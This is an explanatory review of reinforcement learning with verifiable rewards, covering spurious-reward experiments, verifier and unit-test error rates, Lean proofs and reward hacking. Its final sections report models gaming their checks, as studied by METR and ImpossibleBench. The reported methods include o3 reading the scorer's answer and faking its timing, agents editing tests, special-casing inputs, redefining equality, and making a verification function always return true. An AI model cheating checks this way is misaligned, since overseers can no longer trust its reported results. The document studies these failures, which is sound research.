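They compared models before and after RLVR on maths, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with a few attempts at each problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models usually overtook them. The table gives the results, in per cent, for one GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B.

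| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Unseen problems, 1 attempt | Unseen problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training can raise the share of problems a model solves in one attempt and lower the share it solves at least once in 256, because it moves probability from some responses to others. Suppose a model solves a problem in one of every 100 attempts on average, which gives it a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256. If training favours other ways of answering and the pass rate drops to one in 1,000, that chance falls to 23 per cent, but the average pass rate over all problems hardly changes.

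A model that guesses at a number hundreds of times may get it right by luck, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. Of 25 school-maths problems that the original model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts, 24 had at least one sound solution. The original model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, including all 19 that the trained model solved. It also gave high probability to the trained model's responses. By contrast, a model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions did better than the model it was trained from at every number of attempts, so model size did not explain the limit on what the trained model could solve.

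Yue and colleagues conclude that the original model limits what current RLVR can achieve. Their results better support the weaker claim that RLVR mostly makes existing abilities reliable. Their own data include exceptions. For example, after 150 steps, the GRPO model solved 97.2 per cent of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, within 256 attempts, against 96.2 per cent for the original. The run in the table lasted 450 steps, whereas R1-Zero's lasted 10,400. Yue and colleagues leave open whether training on a larger scale would eventually overtake the original model. When they sampled 32 answers per problem instead of 8, pass@k improved slightly at high k, but the original model still scored higher.

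It is also hard to distinguish a new ability from a more reliable one. Yue and colleagues admit that even random typing would produce a correct solution after enough attempts. A model that goes from one success in a million to one in two has, for practical purposes, gained an ability. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that models trained with RLVR "spontaneously develop strategies" such as breaking a problem into intermediate steps. The original models in Yue and colleagues' study sometimes did this too, but a strategy is much more useful when a model uses it consistently.

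### Gains from wrong and random rewards

If RLVR mainly brings out existing abilities, the reward may not have to be correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and replaced the usual reward with progressively worse ones. Before training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
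|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The model itself had favoured the wrong answers, so many were close to the truth and could reward largely sound reasoning. This does not explain the gain from rewards assigned by coin toss. Shao and colleagues partly explained that gain by the model's habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although it had no means of running the code. It did this in 65 per cent of its answers, and those answers were correct much more often than the rest. After training on coin tosses, it wrote code in as many as 95.6 per cent of its answers. Making each response begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python produced much of the gain without any training, raising the score by 15 points.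 The same sentence lowered the score of Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

Random rewards cannot favour Python, and GRPO's advantages under them average out to zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the shift towards Python to the clip function, which limits how far one update can change a probability. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. The limit holds back rare tokens more than common ones, so training drifts towards what the model already tends to write. Without clipping, results rose or fell by chance.

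The effect depended heavily on the model. Llama models and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly stayed level or got worse with random or wrong rewards. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards clearly did better than the alternatives on the 2025 AIME, whose problems are newer than the model. The alternatives changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. In the revised version, Shao and colleagues say that large gains from random rewards need not reflect a real improvement in capability, and they recommend using random rewards as a control.

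### Was it memory?

Another explanation is that the pretraining data included the test problems (contamination), and later training only helped the model recall them. Gupta and Joshi cite a check in which a Qwen model could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of MATH-500, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. On the new calculation problems in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, random and wrong rewards gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B at most small, unstable gains.

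Contamination probably inflated the original result, but other experiments show that it doesn't fully explain the gains. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) rewarded only the format and length of answers, arranged training so that clipping had no effect, and still found considerable gains on tests released after the Qwen models. Format and length are not random, though, and may favour complete answers. Chen and colleagues argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) that the problems they trained on were absent from the model's pretraining data. They attribute the gains to the model's strength, because a more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers for a coin toss to reward.

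Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that the baseline is too weak. To support a claim of improved reasoning, they say, a trained model should at least beat the original model with a better prompt, such as one that includes a few worked examples, since a better prompt requires no training. The Python sentence supports their point, because it produced 15 of the 21.4 points that Shao and colleagues gained with coin-toss rewards.

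Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed recent evidence in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They used random rewards to train checkpoints of OLMo-2, which are copies saved at many points during pretraining and during mid-training, a later stage with more carefully chosen data. They then tested the results on newly generated school-maths problems, which the model can't have memorised. For a checkpoint saved soon after mid-training began, random rewards raised accuracy from 13.5 per cent by an average of 26.8 points over eight runs. Four of those runs, which ended between 59.0 and 77.5 per cent, account for nearly all of this gain. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

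Mao and colleagues then replaced the training questions with random tokens. As long as the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs went from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23 per cent. The prompt seems to have triggered a way of working that the model already had, which chance updates sometimes made more consistent. Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for all of this, because when Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints on the same stored answers with the same coin tosses, the later checkpoint still gained more on average. With one set of answers, the average gain was 13.7 points for the later checkpoint and 2.9 for the earlier one. Random rewards can't replace correct ones in practice, though, because someone needs an answer key to tell the good runs from the bad.

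### How much can one bit teach?

Even a correct reward gives a model little to learn from. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compares it with pretraining in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, the model predicts each token and is then given the correct one. Ord estimates that this provides no more than 16 bits of information per token early on and about 3 bits for most of training. In RLVR, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it receives a reward, and perhaps a million on long software tasks. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit per attempt, so RLVR provides tens of thousands to a few million times less information per token than pretraining.

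One bit is the maximum, and only a pass rate of one in two achieves it. In general the outcome of an attempt contains

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This gives 0.81 bits at a pass rate of one in four and 0.08 at one in 100, so choosing problems of suitable difficulty also determines how much information each attempt can supply. R1-Zero's training produced about 5.3 million answers. The verdicts on their correctness therefore contained at most 5.3 million bits, about as much as the plain text of one novel. On Ord's estimates, GPT-4's pretraining data offered some 30 trillion.

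Ord himself raises the main objection, that some bits are more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, but much of what a model learns in pretraining is useless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. He adds that his figures are upper limits and that graded rewards could supply more than one bit, though he doubts a model could use more than a few.

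When Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for including the word "python", it wrote code in over 99 per cent of its answers after 20 steps, and its maths score rose at least as much as with the Python sentence. This suggests that a little feedback on the choice between code and prose can change the results a great deal, because that choice affects the rest of the answer. But this works only if the model can already write useful code. A novel's worth of right-or-wrong verdicts could not have taught R1-Zero language and mathematics from nothing. Ord expects this kind of training to produce great skill in the areas that developers choose and fewer unplanned abilities elsewhere.

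### The same reward with less pretraining

Mao and colleagues came closest to separating the two causes. They trained OLMo-2 checkpoints with correct rewards for 500 steps on the same task, varying only the amount of pretraining. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, the rewards raised accuracy by an average of 0.4 points. After 3,896 billion tokens, they raised it by 79.5 points, from a starting accuracy of 2.5 per cent.

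A checkpoint's accuracy before reinforcement learning does not fully predict how much it will learn, evidently because pretraining prepares the model in ways that this score does not measure. Two checkpoints that both began at 3.5 per cent reached 8.5 and 55 per cent in their best runs. Results also varied by task. With correct rewards, the checkpoint pretrained on 462 billion tokens reached 97.5 per cent on looking up invented facts, but only 8.5 per cent on school maths.

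Pretraining therefore did the most to solve the problem that Irpan called learnability. A right-or-wrong reward still fails when the model has had too little pretraining. Correct rewards also matter. At the 3,896-billion-token checkpoint, they brought an average gain of 79.5 points, while random rewards brought only 4.3. But a correct reward helps only on problems that the model sometimes solves. For tasks that it almost never completes, designers still need easier problems, demonstrations or partial credit.

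## How often are answer checkers and unit tests wrong?

When a verifier misjudges an answer, the reward is wrong too. A verifier can reject a correct answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). Verifiers make both mistakes even before a policy has learned to exploit them.

### Maths checkers and answer keys

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based answer checkers. They took 1,000 problems from each of four maths training sets, collected answers from several models, and had the language model GPT-4o judge whether each answer matched the key. GPT-4o's verdicts closely matched human ones on a sample of 1,000. More than 99 per cent of the answers that the checkers accepted from a strong reasoning model were right. But on average the checkers accepted only 86 per cent of the right answers. For example, a checker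 may fail to match 180 minutes with 3 hours.

The share of right answers accepted fell to 78 per cent on the hardest of the four sets and below 60 per cent on general science questions. It was also lower for stronger models, because they solve more of the complicated problems whose answers are hard to compare.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, collected 226,000 answers that another checker had marked wrong, and found that 38.5 per cent of them were right. They counted an answer as right only if two language models both judged it right, and when they reviewed 200 of the answers counted as right by hand, they disagreed with one. Their figure is a share of rejected answers, while Huang and colleagues' 14 per cent is a share of right answers. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right. A checker that rejects 14 per cent of right answers rejects 112 of them along with the 200 wrong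 ones, so 36 per cent of its rejections are mistakes.

In Xu and colleagues' data, checkers most often rejected correct answers because the answer or the key contained ordinary language. Formatting was the next most common cause, followed by notation, such as an interval where the key has an inequality. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote correct answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning, so every rejection was a mistake. Over 307,420 verdicts, four verifiers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the same inputs, and two configurations of one software library disagreed about half the time. Xin designed the rewrites to test the verifiers, so these rates may not hold for answers that models write. Gupta and Joshi add that the same audit found a checker that wrongly accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the correct number is 10,000 or more, presumably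 because it tolerates small relative errors.

False negatives make a sparse reward sparser. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' training runs, the checker rejected all eight attempts on 50 per cent of the problems, while their language-model judges rejected all eight on only 35 per cent. The policy had therefore solved 15 per cent of the problems at least once without getting any credit, and the developer would have seen those problems as too hard for it.

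Having a language model compare the answers instead can produce more errors. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried both methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to the 500 problems in MATH-500. The rule-based checker rejected 52 right answers, including a decimal that the key gave as a fraction, and accepted no wrong ones. The language model rejected 81 right answers and accepted 168 wrong ones, so it misjudged about half of the answers. One response it accepted had miscopied the sum to be calculated and ended in a row of empty boxes.

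Gupta and Joshi cite a stricter reward model, which accepted only 2 per cent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 per cent of right ones. Huang and colleagues got better results by combining rules with a language model that reviewed only the answers the rules had rejected. The combination recognised about three percentage points more of the right answers, and at least 98 per cent of the answers it accepted were right. Training Qwen2.5-7B with it took 25.7 per cent longer and raised the average score on six maths tests from 55.0 to 57.3. But a more accurate judge did not always provide a better reward, because the policy learned to fool one that the team had trained specifically for checking.

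All these comparisons with an answer key assume that the key is right. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research organisation. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the organisation corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the original 350. Its changelog does not separate wrong answers from faulty questions, but either can cause a verifier to reject a correct solution. Epoch could have people review a few hundred problems thoroughly, but the collection from which Xu and colleagues drew their problems has more than 250,000.

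### Unit tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 software problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of the problem and changes the code, and its solution counts only if it passes every hidden test. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024.

OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026, and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had audited the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent:

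- In 35.5 per cent, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution does not need. In one case they import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covers a single bug, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.
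- The remaining 5.1 per cent had other faults.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model had trouble with them. It amounts to 82 problems, so the error rate for the whole benchmark is at least 16.4 per cent. The rate could be higher because the audit left out 362 of the 500 problems.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks from the data company Scale. According to *SWE-Bench Pro*, the paper that introduced it, a professional engineer had reviewed every problem, clarified its description and removed ambiguous tests. OpenAI then audited the 731 public tasks and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4 per cent of all the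 tasks, and engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported a separate audit of the whole set that found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. In September 2026, Scale published a revised version, and its research arm, Scale Labs, acknowledged that benchmarks built from open-source bug reports have real limitations.

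Tests can also be too lenient, so that an incomplete fix passes. In OpenAI's audit, this was the fault engineers chose most often for 9.4 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite researchers who wrote 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and saw models' success rates fall by up to 28.9 per cent. They also cite a study that searched for wrong solutions that would pass SWE-bench Verified's tests and found one for 28.5 per cent of the tasks it sampled. Stricter tests can be hard to write. When a language model wrote new tests to close such gaps, 61.9 per cent were defective and rejected the reference solution.

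These are benchmarks, so they are only indirect evidence about the tests developers use in training. Some training tasks do come from similar sources. For example, NVIDIA also rewarded Nemotron 3 Super for passing repositories' own tests. But developers often drop problems that the policy never solves, which removes many of those with impossible tests. This doesn't remove problems whose tests accept wrong code, because the policy appears to solve them.

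### What random errors do to training

Let p again be the policy's pass rate, and suppose the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability f and rejects a right one with probability m, regardless of what else is in the answer. Right answers earn a reward of 1 with probability 1 − m and wrong answers with probability f, so the expected reward is

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f = f + p(1 − m − f).

The first term, f, does not depend on the policy, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean reward. If 1 − m − f is positive, the expected reward still rises with p, so training still favours correct answers, but the signal is weaker than with a perfect verifier. With f at 0.1 and m at 0.2, a gain in accuracy raises the expected reward by 70 per cent as much as it would with a perfect verifier. If 1 − m − f is zero, the reward contains no information about correctness, and if it is negative, training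 favours wrong answers.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the strength a little. In the earlier example, where a quarter of the answers were right, a right answer's advantage was 2.31 higher than a wrong one's. With these errors, the average difference in a large group is 0.7/√(0.275 × 0.725) ≈ 1.57, about two-thirds as much.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same factor and shows that, in its model of training, wrong answers die out when the factor is positive and take over when it is negative. According to Gupta and Joshi's account, the paper's experiments on code generation mostly agreed with this. But at a factor of 0.3, final performance was 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 for a clean verifier. Hard problems may help explain why false positives did more damage.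 If a policy is right once in 100 attempts and the verifier accepts 5 per cent of wrong answers, about five in every six rewards go to wrong answers.

Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82 to 72.02 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.85 per cent with correct rewards. The formula gives a factor of 0.2 here, so training was weaker but still worked. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30 per cent, which the formula does not predict. In another study, which used a fixed amount of training and a KL penalty, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. So random error is not always harmless in practice. Most of this evidence is also about one family of models, as 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that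 trained a policy used a Qwen model.

### When one kind of wrong answer passes

The calculation changes if the errors depend on something that the policy can control. Suppose honest attempts at a problem earn a reward 30 per cent of the time, while some particular kind of wrong answer passes 95 per cent of the time. If the policy gives that wrong answer in a share s of its attempts, the expected reward is

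0.95s + 0.30(1 − s) = 0.30 + 0.65s.

The reward is highest when the policy always gives the wrong answer that the verifier accepts. If all the rewards for honest work were deserved, true accuracy is 0.30(1 − s), where s is the share of attempts that give this answer, so accuracy falls to zero as s rises to 1. A test of the verifier before training could easily miss this problem because the verifier's average error rate can be very low. If the policy gives that answer once in 100 attempts and the verifier makes no other mistakes, the verifier accepts only about 1.4 per cent of all wrong answers, and 1 − m − f is 0.986.

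A policy doesn't always learn to give a wrong answer that the checker accepts. It can't be rewarded for an answer it never tries, and honest work may improve quickly enough to become the better option. But the usual training statistics don't show whether the policy is learning the wrong answer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what a developer observes during training is in general not enough to detect accepted errors. The paper's correction requires separate audits of whether answers are right.

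Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built different faults into a verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They chose this task because they could compute the true answers and track real accuracy throughout. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, whose accuracy rose from about 20 to about 90 per cent with a correct verifier.

| Fault in the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
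|---|---|
| Reverses a moderate share of verdicts at random | Slower rise to a similar level |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | Slower rise to a similar level |
| Rejects all answers in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

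The policies learned to avoid the verifier's false negatives. When it rejected correct answers in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive words that caused the program that checked the language to misidentify it.

Egashira and colleagues attribute the two words' different effects to the behaviour that accompanied each one. A policy could begin with "Certainly!" and still do the sum properly, but once every answer passed, the reward gave it no incentive to improve. To include "python", the policy wrote code that it could not run and made up the output. The same word had helped Shao and colleagues' model, whose answers were already right more often when they included code. The effect of a false positive therefore depends on whether the behaviour it rewards tends to come with right answers, and on how often the policy already behaves that way.

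The overall number of errors predicted the results poorly. A verifier that accepted close answers on only one side of the true value accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results. The one-sided reward probably taught the policy to overestimate or underestimate. Using a correct verifier at one step in ten mostly repaired the runs that had levelled off, but the "python" run still collapsed unless it used the correct verifier at every second step.

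These faults were artificial and the tasks simple. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models on programming problems whose original tests were naturally weak. Close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, but such programs did not become more common over 800 training steps, and accuracy on unseen problems hardly changed. This is probably because a gap in one problem's tests does not help with the next problem, whereas "python" earned a reward everywhere. Most of the undeserved reward came from problems that could have been identified in advance by inspecting their tests.

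### Right answers and valid arguments

Gupta and Joshi point out that a right answer reached through flawed steps is also a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning. The problem occurs outside maths too. In August 2026, Scale Labs reported a test of 16 AI systems on 750 real patient cases, in which up to one in five correct verdicts relied on an investigation that the case writers had explicitly prohibited.

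A proof may have no final answer to compare, because the task is to produce the argument itself. But models have become much better at writing proofs. An OpenAI model wrote proofs at gold-medal level for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, and Scientific American interviewed two members of the team behind it. In February 2026, OpenAI published its attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research problems from leading mathematicians. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that the problems require complete arguments in specialised fields, and that it is hard to tell whether those arguments are correct without expert review. By September, OpenAI was claiming that GPT-6 Astra had resolved or made substantial progress on problems open for decades, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

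Expert review is too slow to supply a reward for millions of attempts. Developers can train another model to grade proofs, but that model also makes errors. Or they can have the policy write the proof in a language that a program can check completely.

### What a Lean proof guarantees

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. The author writes a theorem as a formal statement, then a proof that derives it from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid, no matter who wrote it or how persuasive it sounds. An author can leave a gap by writing `sorry`, but Lean reports the gap. If the kernel accepts a proof with no gaps and no extra axioms, the formal statement follows from Lean's rules, barring a bug in the kernel.

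A proof that Lean accepts is a much stronger guarantee than passing unit tests, which cover only some inputs. But the guarantee applies to the formal statement, and somebody has to translate the original problem into that statement. A mistake in translation can make a true theorem false. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, subtraction stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. The familiar rule a − b + b = a is then false, because 2 − 3 + 3 gives 3, and a policy asked to prove it would fail however good it was. A mistake can also make a theorem too easy. If the translation accidentally requires a number to be both greater than 5 and less than 3, no such number exists, and Lean will accept a proof of anything about it.

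Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman audited five Lean benchmarks and reported 4,833 issues, 398 of which they confirmed by mechanical proof, according to Gupta and Joshi. Some statements were trivially true and others were impossible to prove. Automatic translation does not prevent mistakes either. One system that translates a proposed answer into Lean before trying to prove it had a precision of 84.5 per cent, so about one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong.

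OpenAI's results from August 2026 show how much of the checking Lean can do. They cover ten problems, each open for at least ten years, and Quartz (2026) reports that the 249-page manuscript came with Lean proofs containing no `sorry`. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that a model produced the mathematical arguments, that its staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and that the company takes responsibility for their correctness. If the proofs add no axioms of their own, a mathematician can check one without following the argument, but she still has to decide whether the theorem and the definitions it uses express the original problem. For a well-known open problem, she can compare them with a published statement.

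In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. For each theorem with a Lean proof, the reader has the same task as in August. An expert must check the whole argument for any result without one. A developer who uses Lean as a source of rewards needs many more statements than this release contains. If a statement is mistranslated, the policy will either be rewarded for proving the wrong theorem or get no reward when it could have proved the right one.

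## Do models learn to cheat tests they are trained on?

A verifier's mistakes do the most damage when the policy learns to produce them. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, warn that if a test suite has gaps, the policy will exploit them and satisfy "the letter of the code but not the spirit". Shortly before this, they claim that the deterministic checks used in RLVR "effectively eliminates the risk of reward hacking", since a model "cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker". Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, makes a similar claim but makes an exception for weak test cases.

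A program can compile and pass its tests without doing its task. A compiler turns a program into something a computer can run, without any information about the program's purpose. Suppose the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, and the tests try 7, 12 and 13. A function that answers yes to 7 and 13 and no to everything else will compile and pass. The score also depends on the test files, the code that compares the outputs and the clock that times the run. Many models now work as agents, carrying out a task in many steps with tools such as a command line. An agent that can access these parts of the scoring system can raise its score without doing the task.

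### What METR saw in o3

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, found that some models altered tests or scoring code, or got hold of the answer the scorer used to check their work (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write fast code for a graphics processor. Its program looked up the correct result, which the scorer had already computed, and interfered with the timing so that it seemed to take almost no time.

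An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of its runs on HCAST, METR's main suite of software tasks. It cheated in about 30 per cent of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring function, though those tasks may also have been harder.

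The true rates may be higher. METR had two ways of finding suspicious runs: looking for unusually high scores and having a language model read the transcripts. When it used both on the same runs of an older model, it found five cases of cheating in total, only two of which both methods found.

The policy that drove the CoastRunners boat in circles had no concept of a race, but o3 could often tell that it was cheating. After o3 produced its plan for the graphics task, METR asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no all ten times. On some other tasks, though, it consistently said that its actions were what the user wanted.

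METR also tried adding instructions to the prompt of one task, with 20 attempts for each version. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, reprints the results:

| Added to the prompt | Attempts that began with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to solve the task in the way its designer probably meant | 95% |
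| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| A statement that the work will help research on Alzheimer's disease, with a request to avoid shortcuts | 70% |

With so few attempts, the differences could be due to chance, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour. People who did METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, and METR knows of only one who cheated in this way. METR adds that people have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

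### Does training teach models to cheat?

o3 was not trained on METR's tests, so it got no reward for cheating on them. METR infers that o3 learned to cheat during training, on tasks that resembled the tests. The inference is reasonable, but other evidence is more direct.

Rogero quotes reasoning that Baker and colleagues at OpenAI recorded from models during training. One passage contains a plan to make a verification function always return true. He also describes an experiment in which researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 further on assumptions about what people wanted and what the grading algorithm rewarded. When the two conflicted, o3 favoured the grader, increasingly so as training went on.

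*Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a set of tasks for agents, reports that an agent learned to hack its verifier during reinforcement learning. The verifier combined fixed checks with a language model that judged the content of the agent's actions. The agent began to put increasingly complex code into its answers, which eventually led the judge to accept wrong ones. The team stopped the hack by adding a check on the style of the answers.

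Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from the reward. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts two accounts: either RLVR withstands false positives and any hacking comes from the model as it was before RLVR, or RLVR amplifies hacking. An experiment by Khalifa and colleagues supports the second account, because a trace of contamination was enough to start hacking that reinforcement learning then increased. *Wrong the Same Way* concludes that RLVR raises the total probability of the answers the verifier accepts but does not change their relative probabilities.

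The objective that Lambert and colleagues used for Tülu 3 shows why this could happen. For a single prompt, the policy that maximises it is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(v(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every accepted answer earns the same reward v, whether it is honest or not, so training multiplies the probability of each by the same factor.

Suppose a model answers a problem correctly in 20 per cent of its attempts and cheats successfully in 1 per cent, so the test accepts 21 per cent. If training raises the accepted share to 95 per cent without changing the ratio of correct answers to cheats, correct answers rise to 90.5 per cent of attempts and cheats to 4.5 per cent. Now suppose the problem is much harder, and the model solves it honestly in only 0.1 per cent of its attempts but still cheats successfully in 1 per cent. If training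 again raises the accepted share to 95 per cent without changing the ratio, 86 per cent of attempts are cheats.

Both accounts can therefore be partly right. The first cheats come from the original model, and training makes them common, especially on problems the model can rarely solve. This calculation treats each prompt separately, but a real policy applies what it learns on one prompt to others. *Wrong the Same Way* finds that this can suppress hacking as well as amplify it. The policy may extend honest methods that work on easy problems to hard ones, but it may also extend tricks in the same way.

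### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

To measure cheating, a researcher normally has to read the code and judge whether a solution is legitimate. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by using tests that can't be passed honestly. A language model changed the tests for tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, so that the tests contradicted the task descriptions. A test might require an answer of 3 when the description implies 2, or the suite might include tests for both answers. The instructions told the agent not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they were flawed. Any pass therefore meant the agent had violated the description.

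To make sure the altered SWE-bench tasks were impossible, the team ran each task's original correct solution and an empty change against the new tests, and dropped the task if either passed. The agents could read and edit the tests and had up to ten submissions.

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value and 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench tasks with one altered value, it passed only 2.9 per cent. SWE-bench tasks involve many files, and the agent also had more tools for them. Zhong and colleagues sorted the cheating into four kinds:

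- editing the tests
- special-casing, where the code recognises a test and returns what it expects
- changing what "equal" means, so that every comparison with the expected answer succeeds
- keeping a hidden count of calls, so that the same input can produce different answers

Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 regularly used all four methods on the contradictory tests. A model can use three of these methods without violating an instruction to leave the tests alone.

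The wording of the prompt mattered more here than it had for METR. The table shows how often GPT-5 cheated on tasks with contradictory tests.

| Change | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| An option to flag the task for a person and stop | SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |

The loosest prompt asked the model to follow the description and pass all the tests. No honest program can do both when the tests are contradictory, so the 92 per cent partly measures which instruction the model favoured. The figures under the strict prompt don't have this problem. Giving models the option to stop also cut o3's rate from 49 to 12 per cent, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

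These rates do not show how often the models cheat on ordinary tasks, because the benchmark's tasks cannot be passed honestly. But OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks showed that impossible tasks are not rare. If a developer trains on such tasks, only cheating earns a reward. Once the policy has learned to cheat, dropping the problems it never solves no longer removes the impossible ones, because it passes them by cheating.

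### When a score depends on how cheating counts

By June 2026, cheating had made one of the best-known measures of AI progress hard to use. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than from any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The result depended on how METR counted those attempts:

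| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It normally counts a cheat as a failure, but a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Discarding the cheats left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model's software and research skills were not far beyond those of competing models.

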